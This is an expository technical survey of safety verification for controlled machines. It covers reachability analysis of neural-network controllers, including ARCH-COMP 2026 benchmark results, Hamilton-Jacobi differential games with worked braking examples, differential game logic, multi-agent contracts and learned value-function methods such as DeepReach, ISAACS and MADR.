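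In a timed automaton, every continuous variable is a clock, and all the clocks run at the same speed. Small extensions to this model make reachability undecidable. Henzinger and colleagues proved that adding a single stopwatch, a clock that the system can pause, is enough. Mitra's *Reachability analysis* explains that the undecidability proof for rectangular automata encodes a simple computer with two counters. A program that decided reachability could then decide whether any such computer eventually halts, which no program can do.

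Questions about a network alone are decidable but can take very long to answer. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repairs an earlier proof that it is NP-complete to decide whether some permitted input produces an output in a given set. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also give fast solutions to thousands of other hard problems. The problem is still NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) traces the difficulty to the ReLU units. If we know which units are on and which are off, the remaining problem is linear and easy to solve, but 256 units have about 10^77 on/off combinations.

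These results apply to methods that must always give the right answer. Reachability tools avoid them by analysing only a limited period of time and by sometimes returning "unknown", so their usefulness in practice depends on how often they return that result.

### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, tests how well reachability tools handle a neural network in the loop. In 2026, four tools attempted twelve benchmarks with neural controllers on the same hardware (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The table gives the time in seconds for each successful proof on some of the benchmarks. A dash means the tool reported no result.

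| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | – | unknown |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67 | – | 825 |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| CartPole | 227 (smaller starting set) | unknown | – | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | – | unknown |
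| Navigation, set-based training | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |

The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and its network has three layers of 64 units and acts every 0.1 seconds. Each of the quadrotor's three position and three velocity components can start up to 0.4 from zero, and it must climb to a height between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there until five seconds have passed. CORA took 33 seconds to prove this. CROWN-Reach, which combines bound propagation with Taylor models, had to divide the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting range was reduced from 0.4 to 0.004, which shrinks the volume of the six-variable starting set to a trillionth of the original.

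No tool proved the docking benchmark safe for the full range of starting velocities. Simulated spacecraft behaved well, but CORA's computed set of reachable states grew uncontrollably over the 40-second time horizon. Sasaki and colleagues blame the nonlinear safety condition, which requires the speed to stay below a limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer. The margin is also very small, since the fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit at the closest starting point is 0.403. JuliaReach completed a proof after halving the range of starting velocities.

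In CartPole, a cart balances a pole. CORA proved the specification after reducing the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original size, which leaves about 2.6% of the starting volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so the analysis passes through the network 500 times, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the enclosures looser.

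Each network had at most a thousand units, and the tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. Linear plants without networks can be far larger. *ARCH-COMP26 Linear Dynamics* (Althoff, 2026) includes a vibrating beam with 200 to 2,000 state variables.

Whether a controller meets its specification can also depend on how the model treats time. Three tools proved that a pendulum controller does so when the network acts at fixed intervals. The same controller fails when the network acts continuously, as immrax assumes. It also fails in the version by Akinwande and colleagues, which replaces the pendulum's continuous motion with discrete steps. They converted the other 2025 benchmarks in the same way and selected 12 problems. CLIPPER solved ten of them and CORA eight, but no tool solved the quadrotor or docking problems,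 although CORA had succeeded with the quadrotor in continuous time.

### Training for verifiability

The navigation benchmark tests whether training can make a network easier to verify. A simple robot must drive around an obstacle and reach a goal after six seconds. The two controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 units. One was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network according to its results from individual states. The other was trained by set-based training, which represents the uncertainty about each state as a set and adjusts the network according to its outputs for the whole set.

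CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the first controller, but only 2.3 seconds for the second. That 180-fold difference on the same task is much larger than most of the differences between tools. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the first controller and 25 for the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. A likely reason is that set-based training favours networks whose outputs vary little across a small set of inputs, which keeps the enclosures tight. The comparison doesn't measure how efficiently the controllers drive, so the second may perform worse in that respect.

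### No contact and almost no air

None of the twelve benchmarks includes physical contact. Even the docking benchmark ends with the spacecraft more than 80 metres apart if they obey the speed limit. Aerodynamic forces are also mostly absent. The cruise-control cars have a drag term, and the airplane benchmark treats aerodynamic forces as part of the forces that its controller sets. The quadrotor's equations include thrust, gravity and rotation, but no drag or wind. The only bounded disturbance in any of the plant equations is an error of 0.0001 in the unicycle's acceleration.

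The competition's separate category for nonlinear and hybrid systems has benchmarks with guards, but none with neural networks or impacts. A drone pressing a probe against a wall in a breeze would combine difficulties that the two categories test separately or not at all.

### From reachable sets to contracts

A reachable-set computation can supply a contract directly. The assumption is the starting set, the disturbance set and the permitted inputs from other components. The guarantee is that the state is in the computed set R(t) at each time t up to the horizon T. For the inspection drone's flight controller, the analysis could start with the drone within 5 centimetres of the path, and allow any gentle path and any outside force up to 3 newtons. If no state in the computed sets is more than 10 centimetres from the path, the flight controller satisfies its contract until time T.

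Analysing the parts separately makes the sets looser, for the same reason that interval arithmetic failed for the cart. A contract that gives a separate range for each shared variable omits the relationships between the variables. In a power grid model described by Geretti and colleagues, analysing two halves of the grid separately would have caused a large error by losing the information about their coupling. CORA therefore computed the reachable sets for the whole grid and used the halves only to bound one error term. Akinwande and colleagues likewise found that CORA and CLIPPER, the two tools that use a common representation for the network and the plant, solved the most problems and usually computed the tightest sets.

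A guarantee that depends on two contracts lasts only as long as the shorter one. If a planner's guarantee lasts 20 minutes and the flight controller's lasts five seconds, the combined guarantee lasts five seconds. To extend it, engineers need a second analysis whose starting set contains the final set of the first. A 20-minute flight needs 240 such analyses, and the computed bound on the drone's distance from its path may grow in each one. If the bound starts at 10 centimetres and grows by 20% per analysis, it reaches 12 centimetres after the first and 62 centimetres after the tenth.

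If the final set fits inside the starting set, the same analysis applies again, as in the unlimited-time test by Kresse and colleagues. The power-grid benchmark requires the system to return to its starting set after a brief fault, and CORA proved this in 299 seconds. The proof also covers later faults if they recur on the same schedule.

The quadrotor proofs can't be reused in this way. They assume the drone starts perfectly level and not rotating, so a final set that allows even a slight tilt can't fit inside the starting set. A proof for the next five seconds would have to start from a range of tilts and rotation rates, which the benchmark doesn't include.

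## What does the theory of differential games add?

Forward reachability analysis computes the states a machine can reach under a given controller. If some of those states are unsafe, the analysis doesn't show whether a different controller could have avoided them. The theory of differential games provides a way to find out. In a differential game, each player continuously influences the same differential equation. In a safety game, one player is the controller, which tries to keep the machine out of unsafe states, and the other tries to push it into them. Control engineers call the second player the disturbance. It represents everything the controller can't choose, such as wind, slopes and other vehicles. Solving the game gives all the states from which a controller can keep the machine safe, and the actions that do so.

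### The value function

Let x be the machine's state, u the control and d the disturbance. The state moves according to dx/dt = f(x, u, d), and u and d must each stay within a fixed set. A function q(x) gives the safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and is negative in unsafe states. The score of a run is its smallest margin between the present time t and a deadline T. The controller maximizes this score and the disturbance minimizes it. The value function V(x, t) is the score when both play optimally.

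The controller can stay safe until the deadline if V is positive, but if V is negative, the disturbance has a strategy that defeats every control signal. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that a numerical score gives the game a value function that a differential equation can describe. Safety itself is a yes-or-no matter, and the sign of the value still shows whether the controller can stay safe.

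The states where V is zero or less form the backward reachable tube. It contains the unsafe states and all the states from which the disturbance can force the machine into them before the deadline. It is called "backward" because the computation starts at the unsafe states and works backwards in time. A backward reachable set contains only the states that lead to danger exactly at the deadline. Suppose a car is 5 metres from a thin pole and can only drive straight ahead at 10 metres per second. In a model without collisions, the car reaches the pole after half a second and is 5 metres past it after one second. Its starting state is therefore in the backward reachable tube for one second, but not in the backward reachable set.

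### Who knows what, and when

The value of the game depends on what each player knows. The controller could plan around a disturbance whose full schedule was revealed in advance, while a disturbance that knew all future control actions could prepare for a swerve three seconds early. The standard rule falls between these extremes and lets the disturbance react to the present control action but not to later ones. Such a strategy is called non-anticipative, which means that if two control signals are identical up to some moment, the disturbance's responses to them are also identical up to that moment.

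This still gives the disturbance an advantage, although real wind doesn't react to a drone's motors. Bansal and colleagues justify the rule by pointing out that one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for whatever the controller does. A worst-case guarantee has to cover it.

In many games, the advantage makes no difference because the game satisfies Isaacs' condition, which requires that the players' best choices at each instant lead to the same result whichever player moves first. The condition holds when the control and the disturbance affect the motion separately, as when a motor's force and the wind's force add up. In such a game, measuring the present wind would not enlarge the set of safe states, but a reliable forecast that narrowed the range of future winds could.

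The condition fails for a motor that runs only fully forwards or fully backwards if the disturbance can reverse the motor's wiring. Whichever of the controller and the disturbance moves second, after seeing the other's choice, can then decide which way the robot goes. Such games have two values, a lower and an upper. Safety analysis uses the lower value, which assumes that the disturbance moves second.

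### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

The value function satisfies a partial differential equation. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, give a version for staying safe that amounts to

min{q − V, ∂V/∂t + H} = 0, with V(x, T) = q(x),

where H = max over u of (min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)).

The terms have the following meanings when the dynamics and the obstacles don't change over time.

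- ∇V · f is the rate at which the motion changes the value. The gradient ∇V lists how quickly the value rises with each state variable, and f is how quickly each variable is changing.
- H is this rate when the controller makes its best choice and the disturbance, knowing that choice, makes the worst one.
- ∂V/∂t is the change in value as the deadline approaches while the state stays the same. It can't be negative, because less time remains for anything to go wrong.
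- q − V compares the present margin with the worst one from now on. It can't be negative either, because the present counts towards the worst.
- V(x, T) = q(x) means that at the deadline only the present margin matters.

The smaller of the two expressions in the equation must be zero. If q − V is zero, the present is the most dangerous moment of the run. If it is positive, the most dangerous moment is still to come, and ∂V/∂t + H = 0, so the value stays constant under optimal play until then.

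V often has creases where it has no gradient, for example where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. Mathematicians therefore use viscosity solutions, which replace V at a crease with smooth functions that touch it from above or below. Hirsch and colleagues prove, under fairly weak conditions on the dynamics and the margin, that the value function is the equation's only viscosity solution.

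### A robot braking before a wall

Take a robot that is p metres from a wall and approaching it at v metres per second. It can accelerate or brake at up to 5 m/s², and a disturbance can push it in either direction at up to 1 m/s². The equations are

dp/dt = −v and dv/dt = u + d, with u between −5 and 5 and d between −1 and 1.

The margin q is the distance p. The best control is full braking and the worst disturbance is a full push towards the wall, so the robot slows down at 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, it needs 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres to stop. Without the push, it would need 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres.

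If the deadline leaves enough time to stop, the value function for an approaching robot is

V = p − v²/8,

which is the distance that remains after the robot has stopped. This formula satisfies the equation. Its gradient is 1 for p and −v/4 for v, so with full braking and a full push, ∇V · f = −v + (−v/4)(−4) = 0. The time derivative is also zero, because postponing a deadline that the robot already meets changes nothing.

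At 15 metres and 10 m/s, the value is 2.5, so the robot can stop at least 2.5 metres from the wall whatever the disturbance. At 11 metres, the value is −1.5. The robot would stop a metre from the wall if nothing pushed it, but a constant push would make it hit the wall at about 3.5 m/s.

Earlier deadlines give smaller tubes. At 10 m/s, the tube extends 8 metres from the wall for a deadline of one second, 12 metres for two seconds and 12.5 metres for two and a half seconds. It doesn't grow after that, because the robot has had time to stop. The safe states outside the tube then form a set that the controller can keep the robot in forever, so the guarantee no longer needs a deadline.

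### The solution as a contract

The solved game has the form of a safety contract. The assumption is the disturbance set, here a push of at most 1 m/s² in either direction. The guarantee is that a robot that starts in the safe set, where p > v²/8, can stay there. For a 3-kilogram drone, this push corresponds to the 3 newtons that the inspection drone's flight controller assumed, so the drone's contract for the air would provide the assumption.

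The disturbance may change at every instant, so the guarantee covers gusts, steady winds and any mixture of them within the limit. It requires no probability distribution for the disturbance. However, a robot that must allow for stronger pushes needs more room to stop. With pushes of up to 2 m/s², it needs 16.7 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and with pushes of up to 4 m/s² it needs 50. With pushes of 5 m/s² or more, no distance is enough. If engineers assume a limit of 1 m/s² and the push is actually 2, a robot that starts braking 12.5 metres from a wall will hit it at 5 m/s.

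The contract allows any controller that brakes fully at the boundary of the safe set. Far from the boundary, the robot may take any action. The value function therefore also provides a control envelope, and a neural network could choose any action inside it. Software that acts at intervals has to start braking a little earlier, as in the cruise-control envelope.

The game also gives the robot's resilience, which Monir and colleagues use to compute contracts for parts with fixed behaviour. At 15 metres and 10 m/s, the robot must slow down at 3.33 m/s² or more, so it can tolerate pushes of up to 1.67 m/s².

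### The cost of a grid

Few games have a solution as simple as p − v²/8. The standard method is to cover the state space with a grid and compute the value at each point, working backwards from the deadline. With 100 points per dimension, the braking robot needs 10,000 points. A machine with six state variables needs 10¹², and one with twelve, such as the benchmark quadrotor, needs 10²⁴. At eight bytes per value, storing the grid takes 8 terabytes for six variables and 8 trillion terabytes for twelve. Even with only ten points per dimension, the grid for twelve variables has 10¹² points.

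In *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*, Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016) report that the computation for an aircraft with four state variables took 12.7 hours and 97 gigabytes of memory on a desktop computer, using 100 grid points per dimension. They put the practical limit at about five variables. Faster computers raise this limit only slightly, because each additional variable multiplies the work by 100. Some researchers now use neural networks to approximate the value function without a grid.

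Games with several machines reach the limit sooner because the state must include all of them, and two quadrotors already have 24 variables between them. A grid solution is also a numerical approximation, so the values between grid points need a separate error bound before a proof can use them.

### The neighbour as an adversary

One way to reduce the computation is to treat a neighbouring machine as part of the disturbance. *NeHMO* (2025) does this for robot arms that share a workspace, with one arm as the controller and the other as an adversary that tries to cause a collision. Each arm can then plan without knowing the other's intentions. But the state still includes the positions of both arms, so the game remains large.

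Chen and colleagues remove variables from the state as well. They divide a system into parts x and y that influence each other. In the equation for x, they replace y with a disturbance that can take any value in y's range at any moment, and they do the same for x in the equation for y. They then solve the two smaller games separately. With 100 points per dimension, splitting four variables into two pairs replaces one grid of 100 million points with two grids of 10,000 points each.

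This is safe because a controller for x that succeeds against every path y could take also succeeds against the path y does take. The same is true of the controller for y. Each part must have its own controls, because otherwise the two solutions might require the same motor to do different things.

The method is conservative because the invented disturbance can do things that the real neighbour can't. Suppose two robots drive along a corridor at 10 m/s, one behind the other. The rear robot can brake at 5 m/s² and the front one at up to 8 m/s². The front robot needs at least 6.25 metres to stop and the rear one needs 10, so a gap of 3.75 metres is enough if the calculation uses both robots' speeds. If the front robot's speed is instead a disturbance that can take any value from 0 to 10 m/s, the adversary can stop the front robot instantly. The rear robot then needs a gap of 10 metres, which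 is 6.25 metres more than necessary.

A contract limits the loss. If the front robot guarantees that its speed will never fall below 6 m/s, the simplified game requires a gap of 1.6 metres, because the rear robot only has to slow from 10 m/s to 6. The full game with the same contract requires 0.6 metres, so the loss shrinks from 6.25 metres to 1. However, the front robot can give this guarantee only if its own path is clear, so safety under the contract also depends on what is ahead of the front robot.

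Chen and colleagues tested their method on an aircraft that had to reach a square target four metres wide. The computed set contains states from which the aircraft is certain to succeed, so a conservative method makes the set too small, whereas in an avoidance problem it makes the set too large. One game used the aircraft's heading and its position along one axis, and the other used its speed and its position along the other axis. Each game treated the missing heading or speed as a disturbance.

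A heading that can take any value is a strong disturbance, so they divided the ranges of the disturbances into sections and solved a game for each combination. The best division, with 16 sections for heading and two for speed, produced a set with 21.7% of the volume of the true set, so it left out nearly four-fifths of the states from which the aircraft could succeed. Finer divisions gave worse results because each game requires the aircraft to stay in one section throughout. The calculation took 50 seconds instead of 12.7 hours, and reassembling the four-dimensional set took another 36 seconds.

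Once each part has a contract, someone must check that the contracts fit together. For each part, *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2020) measures how far the disturbance allowed by the neighbours' guarantees exceeds what the part assumes, then adds up these distances. If the front robot guarantees a speed of at least 5 m/s and the rear robot assumes at least 6, the mismatch is 1 m/s. When the total is zero, the contracts are compatible, and the robots don't need to communicate because each already has the others' contracts.

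### Games that don't combine

Solving games separately can also give the wrong answer when the games share a controller. Hirsch and colleagues give an example with a number x that starts at −2 and changes at the rate u + d. The control u is between 0 and 1, the disturbance d is between −1 and 1, and the game lasts four seconds. The controller succeeds if x ever enters the interval from −1 to 1, or if x is below 1 at the end.

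The disturbance can prevent either outcome separately. With d = −1, x never rises, so it never enters the interval. With d = 1, x rises by at least 4 and ends at 2 or more. But x can't get from −2 to 1 without passing through the interval, so the disturbance can't prevent both outcomes in the same run, and the controller always wins the combined game even though it loses each separate game.

Solving a separate game for each safety requirement can give results that are too optimistic. A drone might be able to avoid one obstacle by climbing and another by descending, but be unable to avoid both at once. Each game would have a positive value, even though no controller could win both together. Contracts for a finished controller don't have this problem, because two guarantees about the same behaviour can hold together. Engineers therefore have to solve the combined game, or choose the controller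 first and then prove the guarantees.

### Testing agents separately

A game treats the neighbour as an opponent because nobody knows what it will do. A regulator might instead publish some reference vehicles and ask each company to test its own vehicle against them. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (Li, Fiaschi and colleagues, October 2026) showed that vehicles that pass such tests can still be unsafe with each other.

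The main example is a line of vehicles, all travelling at speed v₀ with a gap g₀ between each vehicle and the next. Each vehicle has a braking rate b and a reaction delay τ. The first vehicle makes an emergency stop. Each following vehicle needs v₀τ + v₀²/(2b) metres to stop after the one in front begins to brake.

Suppose the speed is 10 m/s, the gap is 8 metres and the reference vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² after half a second. The reference vehicle then needs 15 metres to stop. Company A builds a vehicle that brakes at 7 m/s² after 0.1 seconds, and company B builds one that brakes at 5 m/s² after 0.75 seconds. Both are safe in front of the reference vehicle and behind it. But if B's vehicle follows A's, it needs 17.5 metres to stop and has only about 15.1, so they collide.

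Li and colleagues call a vehicle future-proof if adding it to any compatible group that contains the reference vehicles never makes the group unsafe. In the example, if no vehicle on the road can brake harder than 10 m/s², a future-proof vehicle must brake no harder than 5 m/s² and stop within 15 metres. Neither company's vehicles meet both limits. Any two vehicles that do are safe together, because the one behind needs at most 15 metres to stop and always has at least 18.

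This rule is close to an ordinary contract. Each vehicle assumes that the one in front will brake no harder than 5 m/s², and guarantees the one behind that it will keep to the same limit. The regulator doesn't have to write the contract down, though, because it follows from the choice of reference vehicles. Publishing more reference vehicles makes the tests harder to pass, but it also increases the number of future-proof designs, because it rules out more of the vehicles that a new design might have to share the road with.

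For the line of vehicles, tests that record the smallest gap can identify every future-proof design. Whether tests can do this depends on what they record. In a second example, robots in a simulated warehouse stop when another robot is in certain of the eight cells around them. Designs differ in which cells those are, so there are 256 designs. Only 38 worked with copies of themselves, and no compatible group contained more than five designs. Robots that yield to the left inevitably collide with robots that yield to the right. If the tests record only collisions and missed deadlines, and the reference robots fit into more than one of the largest possible compatible groups, no sound test can approve any design.

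Li and colleagues consider differential games theoretically sound but think they require too much computation when there are many agents. They note that formal verification needs a model of every agent, which competing companies may keep secret. A contract weakens this objection because it requires only a limit on each agent's behaviour. Someone still has to choose the limit, which amounts to choosing a convention for everyone.

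### Differential game logic

Differential game logic avoids grids by describing a game as a short program and reasoning about it symbolically. It extends the differential dynamic logic of KeYmaera X to hybrid games, in which players make discrete choices and influence continuous motion. One player, Angel, usually makes the controller's choices, and the other, Demon, makes the environment's.

A version of the braking game repeats four steps:

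1. Angel chooses an acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s².
2. Demon chooses a push between −1 and 1 m/s².
3. Demon lets the robot move for any length of time up to the length of a control cycle.
4. Demon decides whether to play another round.

Angel wins if the robot has not reached the wall when Demon stops. Demon can stop at any moment, so Angel has to keep the robot safe throughout. Demon sees the acceleration before choosing the push. Swapping the first two steps would instead let Angel see the push before choosing the acceleration. The push stays constant during a round, unlike in the continuous game.

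If α is a game and φ is a goal, the formula ⟨α⟩φ means that Angel has a strategy that achieves φ whatever Demon does. The formula [α]φ means that Demon has a strategy that achieves φ whatever Angel does. The rules of the logic break a game into smaller ones. For instance, if Angel chooses which of two games to play, Angel needs a winning strategy for only one of them, but if Demon chooses, Angel needs one for each.

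*Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure to compute control envelopes automatically. Its algorithm gives each point in the game a formula that describes states from which Angel can win the rest of the game. At each decision, the envelope allows every action that leads to a state where the next formula is true.

In their introductory example, Angel must keep a position x above zero. In each round, Angel can either add a number a to the velocity v any number of times, or subtract 1 from v and choose a new value for a. Demon then chooses how long x changes at the rate v. When the motion starts, x must be positive and v must not be negative, or Demon could wait until x fell to zero. The second option lowers v by 1, so it is safe only if v is at least 1. The first is safe if v is at least zero or if a is positive, because Angel can then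 add a until v is large enough. With x = 3, v = 0.5 and a = 2, the envelope allows the first option but not the second.

Loops are the difficult part because the algorithm has to guess an invariant for each one. It then checks the guess, so a bad guess can prevent a solution but can't produce an unsafe envelope. The algorithm can also solve the game for Demon. If the two solutions together show that every state is a win for one player or the other, the envelope is as permissive as possible.

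Kabra and colleagues solved five new problems in 21 to 233 seconds each, and neither of the two earlier tools they tried could solve any of them. One problem involves a surgical robot that must keep its tool within set boundaries while the surgeon pushes on it. Another involves a train whose controller chooses when to intervene. The train model requires time to advance by a minimum amount in each round, because otherwise the controller could win through Zeno behaviour.

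The envelopes contain symbols for quantities such as the braking rate, so one solution covers every permitted value. A grid-based method would have to repeat the computation for each value or add a dimension for each symbol. But the method depends on computer algebra, which becomes slow for complicated dynamics, and the examples deliberately keep the dynamics simple. On 25 problems in which a simplified quadcopter could only move up or down as it flew forwards, the algorithm solved 17 and ran out of time on the other eight, while an older tool designed for such problems solved all 25.

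### A third player

Treating every other agent as an opponent can be far too pessimistic. Suppose two robots drive towards each other along a corridor at 10 m/s, and each can brake at 5 m/s². If both brake, they need 20 metres between them to stop in time. If one robot must plan for the other to keep coming, no distance is enough unless it can back away.

*Three-player Differential Game Logic* (Butte, 2026) adds coalitions to the logic. Each of the three players has a goal, and a coalition wins if it can achieve all its members' goals whatever the remaining players do. In the paper's example, a car driver and a motorcyclist arrive at a filling station that has only enough fuel left for one of them. The attendant doesn't mind who gets it. The driver can't be sure of getting the fuel without help, but can in a coalition with the attendant. A coalition of all three can't win, because the driver's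 and the motorcyclist's goals conflict.

Butte proves that every formula in the new logic has an equivalent in the two-player logic. The translation treats each coalition's members as Angel and the other players as Demon. Coalitions therefore don't make new kinds of theorems possible, but they make it easier to state who is cooperating with whom.

Treating robots as a coalition is a strong assumption. The proof shows that the members have a joint strategy that works, but independently built robots may follow different strategies. In the warehouse, the left-yielding and right-yielding robots were all trying to avoid collisions, but they followed different conventions. A contract between the robots would have to specify the convention as well as the shared goal.

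### An airship in unlikely winds

The airship network flew 30,000 simulated steps without a crash but failed verification, which shows why the disturbance should be modeled as an opponent and not just as random noise. Teuber and colleagues wanted a network to steer an airship around obstacles in turbulent wind. Earlier research had modeled this problem as a differential hybrid game, in which the wind can change continuously during the motion. Teuber and colleagues converted that game's contract into differential dynamic logic and proved it safe, which gave them a control envelope for VerSAILLE.

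They trained the network for 1.4 million steps in a simulator that chose the turbulence uniformly at random. After the successful test run, they expected verification to show that the network was safe or almost safe. Instead, for obstacles of one fixed size, verification found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The analysis took 4.1 hours and produced 72 regions with concrete counterexamples.

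The problem had not appeared in simulation because the dangerous behaviour required particular sequences of turbulence. Suppose a crash requires the wind to be in the worst tenth of its range for ten steps in a row. If the simulator draws the wind independently at each step, a given ten-step sequence has a one in 10 billion chance of being this bad, and the chance of seeing one in 30,000 steps is about three in a million. A real gust that lasted ten steps could easily produce the same sequence. The game's disturbance set includes that sequence, however rarely the simulator would generate it.

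## Can learned value functions extend the game to realistic robots?

A solved differential game supplies both a control envelope and a contract, but grid methods only work up to about five state variables, and a quadrotor has at least 12. A neural network can replace the grid by estimating the game's value for a given state and time. A network with three layers of 512 units stores fewer than a million numbers, compared with 10²⁴ for the quadrotor's grid.

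Training the network is difficult because nobody has the correct values for it to learn. Researchers have instead used the game's equation, simulated play against a learned opponent, and simulated optimal control.

### Fitting the equation

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, train the network to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation at randomly chosen states and times. The loss has two parts:

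- at the deadline T: |V(x, T) − q(x)|
- at the sampled times: λ × |min{q − V, ∂V/∂t + H}|

Here q is again the safety margin, and λ balances the two parts. Both parts are zero for the true value function. The first part is needed because a network that gave every state the same value, lower than any possible margin, would satisfy the equation exactly. Training starts at the deadline, where the value is q, and gradually extends to earlier times.

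The loss depends on the network's gradient as well as its output. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient jumps from one constant to another. Bansal and Tomlin used sine activations instead, which reduced the average error by about a factor of ten.

One test of the method was a pursuit game between two vehicles, which needs only three variables if the state describes their relative position and heading. After 16 hours of training on one graphics processor, the network misclassified 0.43% of the state space by volume. Describing each vehicle separately doubles the number of variables to six, but training took only an hour longer and the accuracy hardly changed. With three vehicles and nine variables, the network found positions from which a pursuer can force two evaders to collide with each other. Solving a separate game for each pair of vehicles misses these positions.

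Bansal and Tomlin suggest that value functions for many robots have a simple underlying structure, as the two-vehicle game does no matter how many variables describe it. They do not expect to escape the curse of dimensionality in general.

Later residual-based solvers have handled more variables. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to games where no formula gives the players' best actions, so a program must search for them. The largest example has 50 variables, which describe 25 pursuit games that don't influence each other's motion. In simulated runs, the pursuers won from 3.6% of the starting states the network classified as safe, compared with 0.9% in a version with ten variables.

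### Training against an opponent

Reinforcement learning needs a simulator but not the derivatives in the equation. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, train a controller and a disturbance by having them play against each other, along with a critic that estimates the value. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give the usual critic loss for a single player. It is the squared difference between the critic's output and the target

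y = (1 − γ)q(x) + γ min{q(x), Q(x′)},

where Q(x′) is the critic's value for the next state under the best action. In a two-player game, the next state also depends on the disturbance, which learns to lower the value while the controller learns to raise it.

The discount factor γ, which is slightly less than 1, stabilizes training but distorts the answer. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a car's margin is 1 until it crashes and −1 from then on. If the crash is n steps away, the discounted value is 1 − 2γⁿ. This is positive when n is 69 or more, so a car that is certain to crash in 70 steps counts as safe.

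Training can also fail to converge, because each network's target changes as the others learn. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that a modified version of the training converges to an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. The theorem does not bound how far the learned value can be from the true value.

Hsu and colleagues tested ISAACS on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compute a grid solution for comparison. The learned controller usually kept the car safe but sometimes failed, so they don't trust its plans without checking them while the car is driving. A program simulates one action from the car's ordinary controller, followed by the learned safety controller. It computes forward reachable sets around this path for all permitted disturbances, enlarges them by the car's footprint and checks for collisions. If there are none, the car may take the action. Otherwise,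 it follows the last fallback plan that passed the check.

With this filter, the car had no violations, even against the worst disturbance from the grid solution. The guarantee comes from the forward reachable sets, so a badly trained network makes the car more cautious but not less safe.

### Learning from simulated control

*MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) keeps DeepReach's residual loss and adds training labels from simulated games. For each randomly chosen state, a program tries 100 random variations of a control sequence, keeps the best and repeats this ten times. It chooses the disturbance using the gradient of the current value network. The smallest margin in the best run becomes a label V̂, and the loss gains a term |V̂ − V|, where V is the network's value for that state.

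A second set of labels comes from searching for the best disturbance while the controller follows the network. If both searches were perfect, the two labels would bracket the true value. The best control against a weak disturbance gives a label that is too high, and the best disturbance against a weak controller gives one that is too low.

The main robustness test used a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables, which flew at high speed towards a pillar of radius 0.5 while adversarial wind pushed and twisted it. Over 100,000 trajectories, MADR kept the quadrotor safe in 98.9% and ISAACS in 86.6%. MADR also rarely overestimated how safe a state was, but it still failed in about 1,100 trajectories.

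A six-variable pursuit game allowed a comparison with a grid solution.

| Method | States classified as unsafe | Overlap with the grid solution |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7.51% | 1.000 |
| MADR | 7.82% | 0.997 |
| DeepReach | 4.60% | 0.969 |
| ISAACS | 0.37% | 0.928 |

The overlap scores are less impressive than they look. More than 92% of the states are safe, so a function that classified every state as safe would score about 0.925. ISAACS scored barely higher because it classified nearly all the unsafe states as safe.

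Teoh and colleagues also flew two small drones against each other in a game with 20 state variables. The networks ran on a workstation, and a motion-capture system measured the drones' positions. The experiment shows that the learned strategies work on real aircraft, but Teoh and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

### Removing the gradient

*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not use gradients of the value network. It applies when the control and the disturbance enter the equations of motion linearly. In continuous time, the best action is then generally an extreme one, such as full thrust or none. For each motor, a program simulates one step at the upper limit and one at the lower limit, and compares the network's values for the resulting states. The control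 should be set to the limit that gives the higher value, and the disturbance to the limit that gives the lower one.

These choices become labels for two policy networks, whose loss is the squared difference between their actions and the labels. The value network learns by regression too. Half of its targets have the form

y = min{q(x), V(x′)},

where x′ is the state after one step with the labelled actions. The other half come from longer simulated runs under the learned policies. Training works backwards through short windows of time. After finishing a window, the program corrects the network against simulated runs, with an extra penalty for states that it wrongly classified as safe, and then freezes it.

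In one test with ten state variables, two cars had to pass a stranded vehicle within eight seconds. From realistic starting positions, the method succeeded in 99.7% of runs, compared with 2.5% for an earlier solver that adds simulated control to DeepReach and 3.5% for a reinforcement learning method.

A quadrotor with 13 state variables had to fly through a gate from random starting states. The success rate was 4.8%, mainly because success was impossible from most of those states. A carefully tuned controller that planned by simulation succeeded 2.1% of the time, and ISAACS never succeeded.

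The largest benchmark had 80 variables, and the controller could directly influence 79 of them. The method's false positive rate was 2.1%, about the same as the earlier DeepReach-based solver's, while ISAACS's was 25.6%. However, this system splits into small parts, which is why an exact solution exists for comparison. The result therefore provides little evidence about how the method would perform on a robot with 80 tightly coupled variables.

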